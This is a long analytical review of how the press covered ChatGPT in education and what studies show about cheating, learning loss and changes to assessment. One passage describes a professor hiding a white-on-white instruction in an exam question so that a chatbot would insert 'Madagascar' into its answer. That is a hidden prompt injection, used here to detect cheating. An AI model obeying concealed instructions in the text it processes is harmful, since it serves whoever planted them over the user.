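Reddit has its own bias toward accusations of cheating, because a student whose lecturer has just accused her is much more likely to ask strangers for advice than one whose work was graded without incident. How often a theme comes up also does not show which side people took.

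### How one article produces four results

Applying each study's method to the same hypothetical article shows why the studies disagree. A local paper reports that a college discovered several essays written by a chatbot, then rewrote its rules and started workshops on using ChatGPT for feedback. The headline is "Chatbot cheats force college to act".

| Study | What it counts | What it would probably record |
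|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | Every theme in an article | One article each for integrity, policy and productive use |
| Sun and colleagues | One main topic and one tone | One positive article about policy and teaching |
| Basch and colleagues | Each mention of a theme | Perhaps two mentions of risk and four of other themes |
| Roe and Perkins | The headline | One negative headline |

Given a hundred such articles, Sullivan's method would find cheating in all of them, Sun's would find it the main topic of none, and neither result would be wrong. A journalist could cite the first study to argue that the press was obsessed with cheating, or the second to argue that it had embraced ChatGPT.

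The choice of outlets and dates also affects the results. Sullivan's sample ends in February 2023, when universities were still deciding what to do, whereas Sun's runs for another twenty months, during which many universities adopted policies and announced programmes. Some of the change from worried to hopeful coverage may be real, but researchers would have to apply one method to the whole period to measure it.

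*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, four common categories for sorting the frames researchers find: how a text explains the technology, how new the text makes it seem, what using it is like, and whether it is good or bad. Studies that used these categories would be comparable, and software could apply them to far more articles than people can read. But *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) found that language models did well at mechanical coding tasks and worse at nuanced ones, so they may be less reliable at judging whether an article blames the student or the college.

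### Was there a moral panic?

Sidorkin makes the fullest case that there was a global moral panic over cheating. He says it peaked in early 2023, began to give way to adaptation by the middle of that year, and had cooled into a "nuanced debate" by 2024. He illustrates this with headlines, from "The College Essay Is Dead" to one on an Australian report of November 2023 about what students said had really happened.

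The sequence is plausible, and the change in New York's policy fits it. But Sidorkin chose the headlines without a sample or coding rules, so another writer could choose different ones. He also supplies some of the best evidence against a panic. Cherie Shields published her article against bans in Education Week on 5 January 2023, two days after the news of New York's block. Roose's column and the Los Angeles Times piece appeared within the next two weeks. A moral panic requires consensus, but prominent newspapers were publishing pieces that disputed the threat at the supposed peak.

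Sullivan's counts cover the same weeks and show a similar pattern. Of 100 articles, 87 raised the subject of cheating, which gives some support to Sidorkin's description of "near-universal anxiety". But 58 discussed good uses for ChatGPT, and more articles described universities as undecided than reported bans. Many academics were also writing in the trade press that their colleagues should adapt.

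Other researchers looked for a particular kind of language and found it. *The dystopian imaginaries of ChatGPT* (2025) describes a "cycle of fear" in journalism after the release, with academic integrity among the recurring fears. Pedersen examined news stories from the first six months for exaggerated claims about ChatGPT and education, and found them. *Transcending the Hype*, which compares the coverage of ChatGPT with that of MOOCs, the mass online courses of the previous decade, concludes that talk of disruption pushed ethical and structural concerns aside. The coverage evidently contained both fear and hype. Close readings like these can show how such language works, but they can't measure how common it was.

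Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared news coverage of AI in general with other news coverage. They used language models to rate 8,924 articles about AI, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. In North America, 33 percent of the AI articles were rated negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. However, North American coverage of AI was less negative than the region's other coverage, of which 41 percent was rated negative.

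North American newspapers were thus more negative in general, and if anything slightly less so about AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the other articles came from the same search for "AI" and are not a cross-section of the news. Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI. The gap shrank to 5 points when they adjusted for the general difference in tone. These findings are not specific to education, but they suggest that anyone who finds many negative articles about ChatGPT should check whether the same newspapers were just as negative about other topics.

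The most careful test of the panic claim is a study from the Netherlands by Dubèl and colleagues, who examined 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. Coverage did not follow the course they had predicted for a panic. Attention rose and then declined, and the average tone did not change. At the level of individual sentences, the share of negative ones fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

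This is good evidence that Dutch newspapers did not panic about ChatGPT during 2023, but weaker evidence about how they covered students and essays. The articles covered topics from office work to search engines, so a short burst of alarm about homework could go unnoticed.

The starting date is also a problem. The Atlantic published its two essays in December 2022, and Sidorkin puts the peak of the panic in the following weeks. If he is right, a study that begins in January 2023 would cover mainly the panic's decline, and its share of negative sentences should fall. Older research is consistent with a sudden change when ChatGPT came out. Cools and two co-authors found that two American newspapers had been more optimistic than pessimistic about AI and automation over the years. Ryazanov and colleagues, whom Sun and colleagues cite, found a shift towards threats and risks after the release.

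Dubèl and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the absence of a panic about ChatGPT. The first is that ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it mostly affects skilled adults, and panics tend to form around vulnerable groups. The second is that journalists and politicians may have become better at handling new technology. The third is that the panic had not happened yet, since few children were using chatbots in 2023. This last explanation is hard to refute because a panic could still come later.

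On this evidence, "moral panic" is too strong a term for the coverage of early 2023. There was a burst of worry about cheating, which some newspapers expressed in extreme terms, but there was no consensus. "Cheating epidemic" was an exaggeration in January 2023, though later surveys of cheating showed that the worry had a basis.

### Whether coverage changes opinions

Researchers who count articles often also make claims about readers. Sun and colleagues, for example, did not survey anyone, but they write that American news media "actively shape public perception" of what matters about AI in higher education.

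Dubèl and colleagues found that news coverage spread awareness of ChatGPT. The share of Dutch respondents who had heard of it rose from 56 percent in January and February 2023 to 88 percent in September and October. Among people who had not yet heard of it, their model predicts that 54 percent of those with high exposure to news about ChatGPT would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure. The study controlled for age, education and use of other media, but people who follow the news may also hear about new software from friends.

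Respondents rated ChatGPT's likely effect from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better). Exposure to favourable or unfavourable coverage made no detectable difference to these ratings, and exposure to coverage with stronger language did not affect how large an impact people expected. This only partly fits agenda-setting theory, because the news brought ChatGPT to people's attention but did not make them think it more important.

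The average rating was 3.58 in the first of these surveys, 3.32 in the spring, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn. The researchers report a slight trend towards more positive views. Their model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so it starts from the spring low and captures the rise that followed. Over the whole period the average barely changed and stayed slightly on the pessimistic side of the midpoint, 4. The later averages also include people who had only recently heard of ChatGPT, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

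One standard deviation more exposure to positive coverage went with a rise of only 0.04 standard deviations in opinion, which could easily be due to chance. The results make a large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The researchers had only a rough estimate of each person's exposure, and errors in such an estimate tend to make real effects harder to detect.

Other research suggests that the press has more influence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, reports that changes in the tone of coverage affect public sentiment over time, and that differences in how media in European countries frame AI are linked to differences in public opinion. That link could run either way, since editors know what their readers already believe. Dubèl and colleagues followed the same people through the year, so their study is better suited to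 the question, but it covered only one country.

*A discourse analysis of worries and concerns on social media* (2023) found that people discussing ChatGPT in education on social media often mentioned media accounts, and that changes in sentiment coincided with reported events. The effect of the coverage is difficult to separate from the effect of the events themselves. When New York blocked ChatGPT, for example, teachers could have been angry about the block itself, regardless of how newspapers described it.

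An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could write two versions of the story about the invented student who had ChatGPT improve her history essay, one presenting it as cheating and the other as tutoring. They could give each version to half of a group of readers, then ask everyone whether colleges should bring back exams. Any difference between the halves' answers would have to come from the frame, though the experiment would measure the effect of one article on one day, which is much less exposure than a year of headlines.

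Sullivan and colleagues suggest that students who keep reading about cheating with ChatGPT may become more likely to try it. They cite earlier research in which students cheated more when they thought cheating was normal or easy. The idea is reasonable, but they did not test it. Overall cheating did not rise at the high schools Lee and Pope surveyed, so any effect of the coverage on total cheating there was probably small.

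## From cheating to lost skills: the argument since 2025

In 2023 most complaints about students and ChatGPT were about fairness. A student who handed in a machine's essay got a grade she had not earned, which was unfair to classmates who did their own work. Since 2025 prominent critics have more often focused on the harm to the student herself, who may finish college without having learned to think. The New Journal's *Inside Yale's Quiet Reckoning with AI* (2025), based on interviews with 14 students, 16 professors and six administrators, describes such students as cheating "not the system but themselves".

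The worry about lost skills was not new. A spokeswoman for New York's schools gave it as a reason for blocking ChatGPT in January 2023, and Emig had argued in 1977 that people learn by writing. But cheating and lost skills call for different remedies. An exam in a hall deals with unfair grades by showing which students can write, but it comes too late to help a student who has spent three years avoiding practice.

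### "Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College"

James Walsh spent months talking to students and professors for *Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College*, which New York magazine published in May 2025. His central figure is Chungin "Roy" Lee, who used AI for nearly every assignment at Columbia University. Slashdot's *Is Everyone Using AI to Cheat Their Way Through College?* quotes Lee's estimate that AI wrote 80 percent of each essay and he added the rest, which he called "my humanity, my voice".

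Lee is a poor guide to the average student, partly because his company benefits when people believe that everyone already cheats. According to Knowt's *Notes on 'Who Wouldn't Cheat?'*, a summary that uses the article's print title, he claimed that most students were using AI to cheat. By then he had also built a program for cheating in job interviews. He later founded Cluely, which sells live AI help and has raised $5.3 million.

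Walsh describes a first-year finance student, whom he calls Wendy, who enjoys writing but wants good grades more. For each essay she tells the chatbot about herself and the course, pastes in the assignment, asks for an outline and fills it in. "You just don't really have to think that much," she said. One of these essays was about Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wanted schools to teach critical thinking.

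Wendy seems to have written many of her own sentences. A free detector rated the Freire essay only 11.74 percent AI-generated, though it rated a passage from Genesis 93.33 percent. Many lecturers would allow students to get an outline from AI, so Wendy may have broken no rule, even though she appears in an article about cheating. Her case is troubling mainly because she left the planning to the software. Bilger put her remark about not having to think in the headline of *As AI Replaces Learning, Concerns Grow*, an article for The College Fix.

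Walsh also spoke to teachers. Brian Patrick Green, who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, stopped assigning essays as soon as he tried ChatGPT. He later assigned a short personal reflection, thinking nobody would use a chatbot for that, but one student turned in a reflection written in robotic language. Sam Williams, a teaching assistant at the University of Iowa, thought that by November about half of his students were using AI for their papers. His department told him to grade the papers as if they were real attempts.

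These accounts are believable, but they can't show that "everyone" cheats. TwinMind's *If AI can do your classwork, why go to college?*, a summary of a podcast interview with Walsh, says that he set out to report on cheating in general and found that everybody he talked to was cheating in some way, "even if they don't think it's cheating". A reporter who asks about cheating will meet many people who cheat, and counting students who don't think they're cheating will raise the number further.

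The article's statistics are also weaker than they look. Walsh cites a survey of 1,000 college students from January 2023 in which nearly 90 percent had used ChatGPT for homework. In two other polls from early 2023, the figure was about 29 percent. He also cites research by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that linked confidence in AI with less effort at critical thinking, but the participants were workers reporting on their own effort, not students taking a test.

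Victor Lee of Stanford, whose high-school surveys found no overall rise in cheating, has argued against the panic over it. Walsh had interviewed Denise Pope, who ran those surveys with Lee. The surveys are much better evidence about cheating than Walsh's interviews, but they do not measure learning, and Wendy could truthfully deny cheating and still have skipped the thinking.

### Hua Hsu in The New Yorker

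Hua Hsu, a staff writer who also teaches English at Bard College, published his essay two months after Walsh's. It opens with Alex and Eugene, two undergraduates at New York University. Hsu also interviewed professors, some of whom had gone back to handwritten work while others tried to interest students in the process of writing.

He noticed that the students "invariably" treated ChatGPT as one more tool, while people over forty talked about its effects. Longreads (2025) highlighted one student's comment on a friend's use of AI: "It's cheating, but I don't think it's, like, cheating".

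Hsu's own argument is about the purpose of college. He writes in *What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?* that teaching the humanities depends on a belief that an idea mentioned in passing may come to matter to a student years later. AI lets anyone feel like an expert, he says, but "it is risk, doubt, and failure that make us human". A one-semester experiment cannot test a benefit that appears ten years later, so this argument is hard to support or refute.

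The title above appeared online, while the print edition used "The End of the Essay". Krause (2025), in *Hua Hsu’s “New Yorker” Essay on AI is a Good Reading Assignment*, admits that the online headline made him "ready to hate" the piece. He decided neither title was right, because Hsu was not describing the end of writing assignments, and he recommended the essay for class discussion. Leddy (2025), in *AI and college writing*, was less impressed, finding "many anecdotes" but little of the rethinking of higher education's purpose that the magazine had promised.

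Interviews are a good way to learn why students use ChatGPT. Wendy uses an outline from ChatGPT because it gets her better grades, and a Yale student called Noor told The New Journal, "We don’t want to risk getting the wrong answer". Both remarks support Warner's complaint that schools have taught students to care about grades above all. But neither Wendy nor an interviewer can tell how well she would think if she had planned her own essays. To find out, researchers would have to compare her with similar students who planned theirs.

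### Three claims about skill

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to an outside aid such as a notebook, a calculator or a chatbot. Most offloading is harmless. A shopper can rely on a list, for example, because the trip isn't meant to train her memory. Offloading becomes a problem for students when they hand over the task that the assignment was meant to make them practise.

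Critics who say AI stops students from thinking may be making any of three claims. The table shows how each applies to the invented student who had ChatGPT improve her history essay.

| Claim | What it would mean for her | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort during the task | She accepts the changes without considering them | A record of what she does while writing |
| Less learned from the task | A week later she cannot explain her own argument about the French Revolution | A test without ChatGPT, and similar students who wrote unaided |
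| Lasting loss of ability | She can no longer write an essay that she could have written a year earlier | Unaided essays from before and long after a period of heavy use, and a comparison group |

Evidence that students put in less effort is often used to show that they learn less, and evidence that they learn less to show that they are losing skills, but each step needs an argument. A student who spends less effort on commas may spend more on her sources. A student who learned nothing from an essay has wasted her time, but she is no worse a writer than before. "Loss" is also an odd word for a skill that a first-year student has not yet acquired, although an employer who needs someone to write a report will hardly care whether the skill was lost or never learned.

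Researchers and journalists have given the problem names that blur these distinctions. "Metacognitive laziness" is about effort, "cognitive debt" suggests harm that comes later, and "brain rot" suggests permanent damage. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that prompts people to reflect on their use of AI, mentions another term, from 2024, "AI-Chatbot-Induced Cognitive Atrophy", for a gradual weakening of judgement.

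### The MIT study of essay writers

The term "cognitive debt" comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the study that journalists cited most often for these claims. The researchers recorded the brain activity of students at universities around Boston while the students wrote short essays. They posted the paper in June 2025, before peer review.

The reported results come from 54 students aged 18 to 39, who worked in three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, one could use Google without its AI answers, and one had no tools. Each student wrote three essays in separate sessions, under the same conditions each time, with 20 minutes per essay. The essay questions, such as "should we always think before we speak?", came from SAT college-admission tests.

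The students wore electrode caps that recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), a measurement of tiny voltage changes caused by brain activity. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different places on the head are related. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the students who used no tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

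After each session the researchers interviewed the students and asked them to quote from the essay they had just written. The ChatGPT group did significantly worse at this than the other two. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays.

Eighteen of the students returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose, but not to the level of the students who had worked without tools from the start. Only this session provides evidence on whether any effect lasts after students stop using the chatbot.

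This is weak evidence, partly because so few people took part. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the students they were compared with had already done so repeatedly. In addition, the former ChatGPT users were returning to an old topic. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* quotes the neuroscientist Adam Green as saying that this may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new one. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed some students to repeat a topic with their original tool.

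The students who switched from no tools to ChatGPT showed increased connectivity, which Green said was the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna suggested that the timing of AI use might matter. Having students write first and consult the chatbot afterwards may be good advice, but this session was too small to establish that.

### Objections to the method

In a formal comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the data but argue that Kosmyna and colleagues read too much into them. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as it had. Their calculation requires a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, while many researchers settle for 80. But some of the original study's comparisons between essay topics involve only two to four essays per group, which is too few even by the looser standard.

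Their objections to the brain analysis are more serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if no real differences existed, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold of 5 percent would produce about 50 significant results by chance. The paper mentions a standard correction for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently the team had applied it.

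In the paper, a "significant connection" is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group with no tools, which does not fit the summary that brain activity falls as help increases.

The paper contradicts itself about the final session. According to one passage, the students who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided quoted their essays more accurately than those who had switched the other way. The discussion section gives the opposite result.

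The quoting test seems sounder, because the difference in the first three sessions was large enough to show up in small groups. But it tests memory for wording. A student who pastes in a sentence did not compose it, so she has little reason to remember it, and if she says the essay feels less like her own, she may be right. The Google group quoted as accurately as the group with no tools, which counts against the theory that every outside aid adds to a "debt".

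The study gives some support to the first claim, that students put in less effort while they write with ChatGPT, but connectivity is an indirect measure of effort. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or an overwhelmed mind. The study could find very little about the second claim, because there is no body of knowledge to learn for an essay on whether to think before speaking. Testing the third claim would take years of observation. Each member of the ChatGPT group used it for about an hour in total, although "over four months" in the paper's abstract makes the exposure sound longer.

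### "Brain rot" in the headlines

Kosmyna and colleagues tried to prevent exaggeration by asking journalists to avoid the words "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios printed that request in an article headlined *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025).

Others went further. According to a subheading in Kumar's (2025) Business Today article, *Is ChatGPT making your brain lazy and dumb?*, the MIT study found that prolonged use "is quietly ruining our ability to think". The New York Times columnist David Brooks asked "Are We Really Willing to Become Dumber?" in a column that AllSides included in its round-up of the coverage. Both are versions of the third claim, which the study did not test.

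More careful reports had subtler problems. Andrew Chow noted in TIME that the sample was small and that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. But he also wrote that the study suggested AI could harm learning "especially for younger users", although nobody under 18 had taken part. He also reported that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay". "Lazier" is a judgment of their character, but students with 20 minutes, a dull question and no grade at stake may just have worked out the quickest way to finish.

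The researchers are partly responsible. They put "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the title and write in the abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". "Underperformed" implies that weaker connectivity is a worse result, though Kosmyna told Scientific American that it need not be. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team warns that the conclusions are preliminary and lists TIME among the outlets that avoided sensationalism. Their employer, MIT Media Lab, was less restrained. Its *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* celebrates a "global media conversation about the cognitive costs" of such tools.

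Academics have made errors too. *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper about a feedback tool that refuses to write for students, says that the effect persisted when participants used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" rather than a ghostwriter. This would matter because it would count against writing coaches too. But the study's groups differed only in which tool they had, and none had to use ChatGPT in that way.

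### Better essays without more knowledge

Yizhou Fan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to ordinary coursework. They randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, with a human expert, with software that analyses writing, or with no extra help. The researchers tracked how the students worked, tested their knowledge and scored their essays.

The ChatGPT group improved its essays the most, even more than the group with the expert. But the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the subject or how well they could apply that knowledge elsewhere. They were equally motivated after the task.

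The groups did differ in how often, and in what order, they planned, checked and revised their work, activities that psychologists call self-regulation. Fan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may encourage "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students let the software monitor and judge the work for them. They present this as a possibility, since working in a different order is not the same as being lazy. In *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, the sociologist Carrigan (2026) doubts the experiment's design but finds the concept useful, because a student who hands over the checking may become more passive about the whole task.

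The term "metacognitive laziness" spread before anyone had a good way to measure what it describes. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers in Hong Kong and Australia published a first scale for it in May 2026.

Gaskell describes the results fairly in the text of *Using ChatGPT Provides Short-Term Performance Gains But Slows Learning*, but the title is wrong. The ChatGPT users learned about as much as everyone else, as far as the experiment could show, and produced better essays.

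Fan's experiment was too small to reliably detect a moderate loss in learning, though its results are reassuring about very large losses. Each group had about 29 students. If ChatGPT wiped out the entire 0.30 standard deviation benefit of writing that Steve Graham and his colleagues found, a comparison between two groups of that size would detect the loss only about one time in five.

The paper's clearer lesson is that a lecturer who graded only the essays would have overestimated what the ChatGPT users had learned, because their essays improved but their knowledge did not.

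### Better practice and a worse exam

The best evidence that students can learn less with a chatbot comes from maths. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers and included input from teachers. The rest had only their usual materials, such as textbooks. All of them then took an exam without AI.

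During practice, the GPT Base pupils scored 48 percent higher than pupils without a chatbot, and the GPT Tutor pupils scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 percent lower than pupils without a chatbot, and the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same. These are relative differences, not percentage points. The table shows the resulting scores if pupils without a chatbot scored 30 out of 100 both times, a number invented for the example.

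| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | about 30 |

Both chatbots seemed to be excellent teaching tools based on practice scores alone. The GPT Tutor pupils more than doubled their practice scores, but they did neither better nor worse in the exam.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* says that most GPT Base pupils asked for the answer, and that the chatbot got it right only 51 percent of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from copying wrong solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would remove that part of the problem but make copying more tempting. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the hints and the teachers' input, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

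Bastani and colleagues first called their paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They later added the words "Without Guardrails", which make the title fit the results much better. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the team work, says more broadly that generative AI makes it harder for students to learn, although the pupils with GPT Tutor did not learn less.

This experiment tests the second claim directly and supports it for pupils who use a chatbot to get answers. It does not test the third claim, because the pupils who did badly had failed to learn from their practice sessions, and there is no sign that they lost maths they already knew. The result also depends on how people use the tool, since a chatbot helped the university students preparing for an exam with prize money.

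The finding may not apply directly to essays. A maths answer copied from a chatbot is useless in an exam with different numbers, but a student who studies a well-made outline might learn something about how to make one, just as people learn about writing from reading good essays. Still, a student who asks for an outline to avoid making one, as Wendy described doing, is behaving much like the pupils with GPT Base.

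### Tests after the tool is gone

One study from 2026 covers a much longer period of ten years. *PAUSE* summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts exercises to each student. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them. They later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained, and the drop lasted.

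The scale is impressive, and supervision rules out help from a chatbot during the test. However, nobody assigned ChatGPT to some students and withheld it from others, so the analysis has to separate its effect from everything else that changed in those years, including the pandemic. Comparing problems that AI could solve with problems it could not would help. The drop is best read as long-term evidence for the second claim. Students who hurried through their exercises retained less, which is a serious problem even if their minds had not deteriorated.

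Experiments of this kind on writing are hard to find. Most essay experiments assess the essay written with the tool or, like Meyer's trial of feedback from GPT-3.5, the revision of a single draft. A better experiment would let a randomly chosen half of a group of students use a text generator for their coursework for one term. All the students would write supervised essays without it at the start and end of the term and again a year later. If the AI users improved less than the others over the term, they would have learned less, though the effect would be temporary if they caught up a year later. If their essays became worse than their first ones, they would have lost ability.

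The researchers would need about 350 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. That is three times as many as Fan and colleagues had and more than six times as many as in the MIT study, but less than half as many as Bastani and colleagues recruited. Recruiting them would probably be easier than persuading half of them to go a whole term without AI, which almost all British undergraduates now use for assessed work. The researchers would also have to find out whether those students had avoided it.

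## From catching students to changing assignments

In December 2022 Krause and Warner blamed the assignments, arguing that schools set essays without teaching students to write. By 2026 a more common complaint was that students wrote essays unsupervised. In Entman's terms, the problem was still that a grade may not show what a student can do, but the cause was now the unsupervised essay rather than the dishonest student. People then argued about what to assign instead.

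### The English regulator's report

The most official version of this argument is the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), which the regulator produced with Advance HE. Between June and September 2026 they gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions, most of them English. They used round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews, according to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026). The regulator's web page also mentions an online survey.

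The two organisations conclude that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge or skills the assessments are meant to test. Goldbach quotes a passage that describes "a significant proportion" of assessments as unsupervised but gives no figure. Students are often unsure what the rules allow, and universities usually cannot tell whether a student followed them. The report warns that this threatens the credibility of degrees and gives students less reason to do the work.

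These are mostly the views of people who teach and study, not measurements. The researchers heard from fewer than three people per institution on average, and those who join a discussion about AI probably have stronger opinions about it than their colleagues do. Scarfe's experiment at Reading is better evidence that AI can do well in unsupervised assessments, although it covered only one subject.

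The regulator recommends "secure" assessments, which are designed to keep students from using AI, and says they are often the most effective. It also says that carefully designed assessments in which students use AI as they would at work will often be good. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post by an official from each organisation, lists presentations, performances and practical work alongside exams.

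Journalists mostly reported this as a call for exams, as in Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). The Guardian's summary was that institutions "should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations". Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, quotes that line and objects that the advice does not mean scrapping coursework. He is right about the text, but the regulator can punish universities whose assessments fall short, as EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) points out, so a nervous university may decide that exams are the safest choice.

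McVitty, who edits the higher education website Wonkhe, found the conclusions "fairly obvious". She thought universities needed advice on how to change their assessments on a tight budget more than they needed another reminder to do so.

### The Brown midterm

Roberto Serrano teaches an advanced course in mathematical economics at Brown University. After a gunman killed two students on campus in December 2025, he set a take-home midterm for the first time, to spare his class the stress of an exam room. It was closed-book, so students were not supposed to use notes or chatbots.

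Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that 40 of 86 students scored 100 and the average was 96. In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder. One question had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT produced a convoluted one, and so did dozens of students.

Serrano announced an in-person final and said he would void the midterm if the two sets of grades did not roughly match. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more skipped the final, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026). Twenty-two of those 27 had scored 100 on the midterm. The 59 students who took the final averaged 48.6, whereas the average had never before been below 65. Tom's Hardware reports that only two of the 59 came within 10 percent of their midterm score.

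These numbers are hard to explain without widespread cheating, but they do not show how many students used AI. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) adds that students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" exams, so some may have copied from each other.

The fall from 96 to 48.6 also exaggerates the effect of cheating. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that enrolment was about three times the usual number, and Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams attracted some of the extra students. Those students might have done badly on any honest exam. Others may still have found it hard to sit in a classroom on that campus, which was why he had chosen a take-home exam. The exam also tested proofs rather than essays.

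Broader evidence also suggests that grades for unsupervised work have become less informative. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university. In courses with a lot of writing and programming, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT came out, and the rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework. A study of that size is better evidence about universities in general than one class is, though some of the extra As may reflect permitted help.

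Brown told Serrano to report each suspected student individually, an instruction he called "ridiculous". A university committee on AI advised staff in July to "de-emphasize punishment", according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026). Serrano wants consequences for cheats, but he has also changed his assignments. He no longer sets take-home exams, and homework does not count towards the grade.

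### The Alcorn State trap

Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid an instruction in a midterm question to catch students using chatbots. The question asked them to compare the Industrial Revolution with today's digital age, AfroTech reports. The hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, was to put the word "Madagascar" somewhere it made no sense. Students reading the screen would not see it, but the text would be included if they pasted the question into a chatbot. In July 2026, Gibson said on TikTok that 32 of his 35 students in two summer classes had failed that part of the midterm.

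If a professor hides an instruction to mention Madagascar in an assignment on the Industrial Revolution, an answer that mentions it is much stronger evidence against a student than a detector's score. Hardly anyone would bring up Madagascar by accident in that essay, so the student has almost certainly submitted a chatbot's text without reading it carefully. The one innocent explanation is that a blind student's screen reader may have read the hidden text aloud, and the professor should check for that before failing anyone.

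The trap provides less evidence about students elsewhere. According to SuperTalk, the failed portion was a discussion post, a kind of assignment that many students probably do not take seriously. The trap also cannot show that the other three students did their own work, since they may have used a chatbot and deleted the out-of-place word. The method stops working once students have heard of it, and Oswalt and Williams report that Gibson does not intend to use it again.

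### The Stanford quizzes

The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026) reports that first-year students at Stanford will take reading quizzes in class and write essays with pen and paper. The university's Civic, Liberal, and Global Education programme made the change after students suggested ways to be judged on what they knew.

The suggestions came from a course in which first-year students had to write policy memos on how Stanford should "promote learning, reduce cheating, and conduct accurate assessments" in the age of AI. Because the memos were required, "demand" is too strong a word for them, and the wording of the assignment implied that there was cheating to reduce. The students produced 109 memos, and in an anonymous peer review they most often commended *Citizenship in the 21st Century Winning Policy Memo* (Ahuja, Chen and colleagues,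 2026). According to Stanford University (2026), the 17 students behind it proposed "understanding checks" and got a meeting with the provost.

The vote still shows that a proposal for closer checking can be popular with the students who would face it. An honest student has good reason to want such checks, because classmates who cheat make her grades look worse. Most students may not agree, however. eWeek's *Colleges Turn to Oral and Handwritten Exams as AI Disrupts Assessments* reports a national survey in which nearly 30 percent of respondents said colleges should make assessments harder to do with AI. The Stanford case provides no evidence yet on whether quizzes improve learning.

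### Exams by hand and aloud

The main remedies rest on different ideas of what has gone wrong.

| Remedy | The problem, according to supporters | The cause |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten or oral exams | Grades do not show what students can do | Nobody watches them work |
| Marking drafts and process | Teachers cannot see how a text came about | They grade only the final version |
| Compulsory AI courses | Students skip the difficult part of learning | They care about grades and do not see why effort matters |
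| Permitted use with disclosure | Students hide what they do | Rules are unclear or unrealistic |

Some prominent educators and universities have come to favour supervised exams. Clay Shirky, who oversees AI in education at New York University, used to encourage students to use chatbots to explore ideas and get feedback. Fortune (2025) reports that he gave this up because students kept using AI to write their papers and skip the reading. He now wants handwritten essays in class, oral exams and compulsory office hours. In May 2026 Princeton's faculty voted to put supervisors in exam rooms, ending a 133-year tradition of trusting students to take exams unsupervised.

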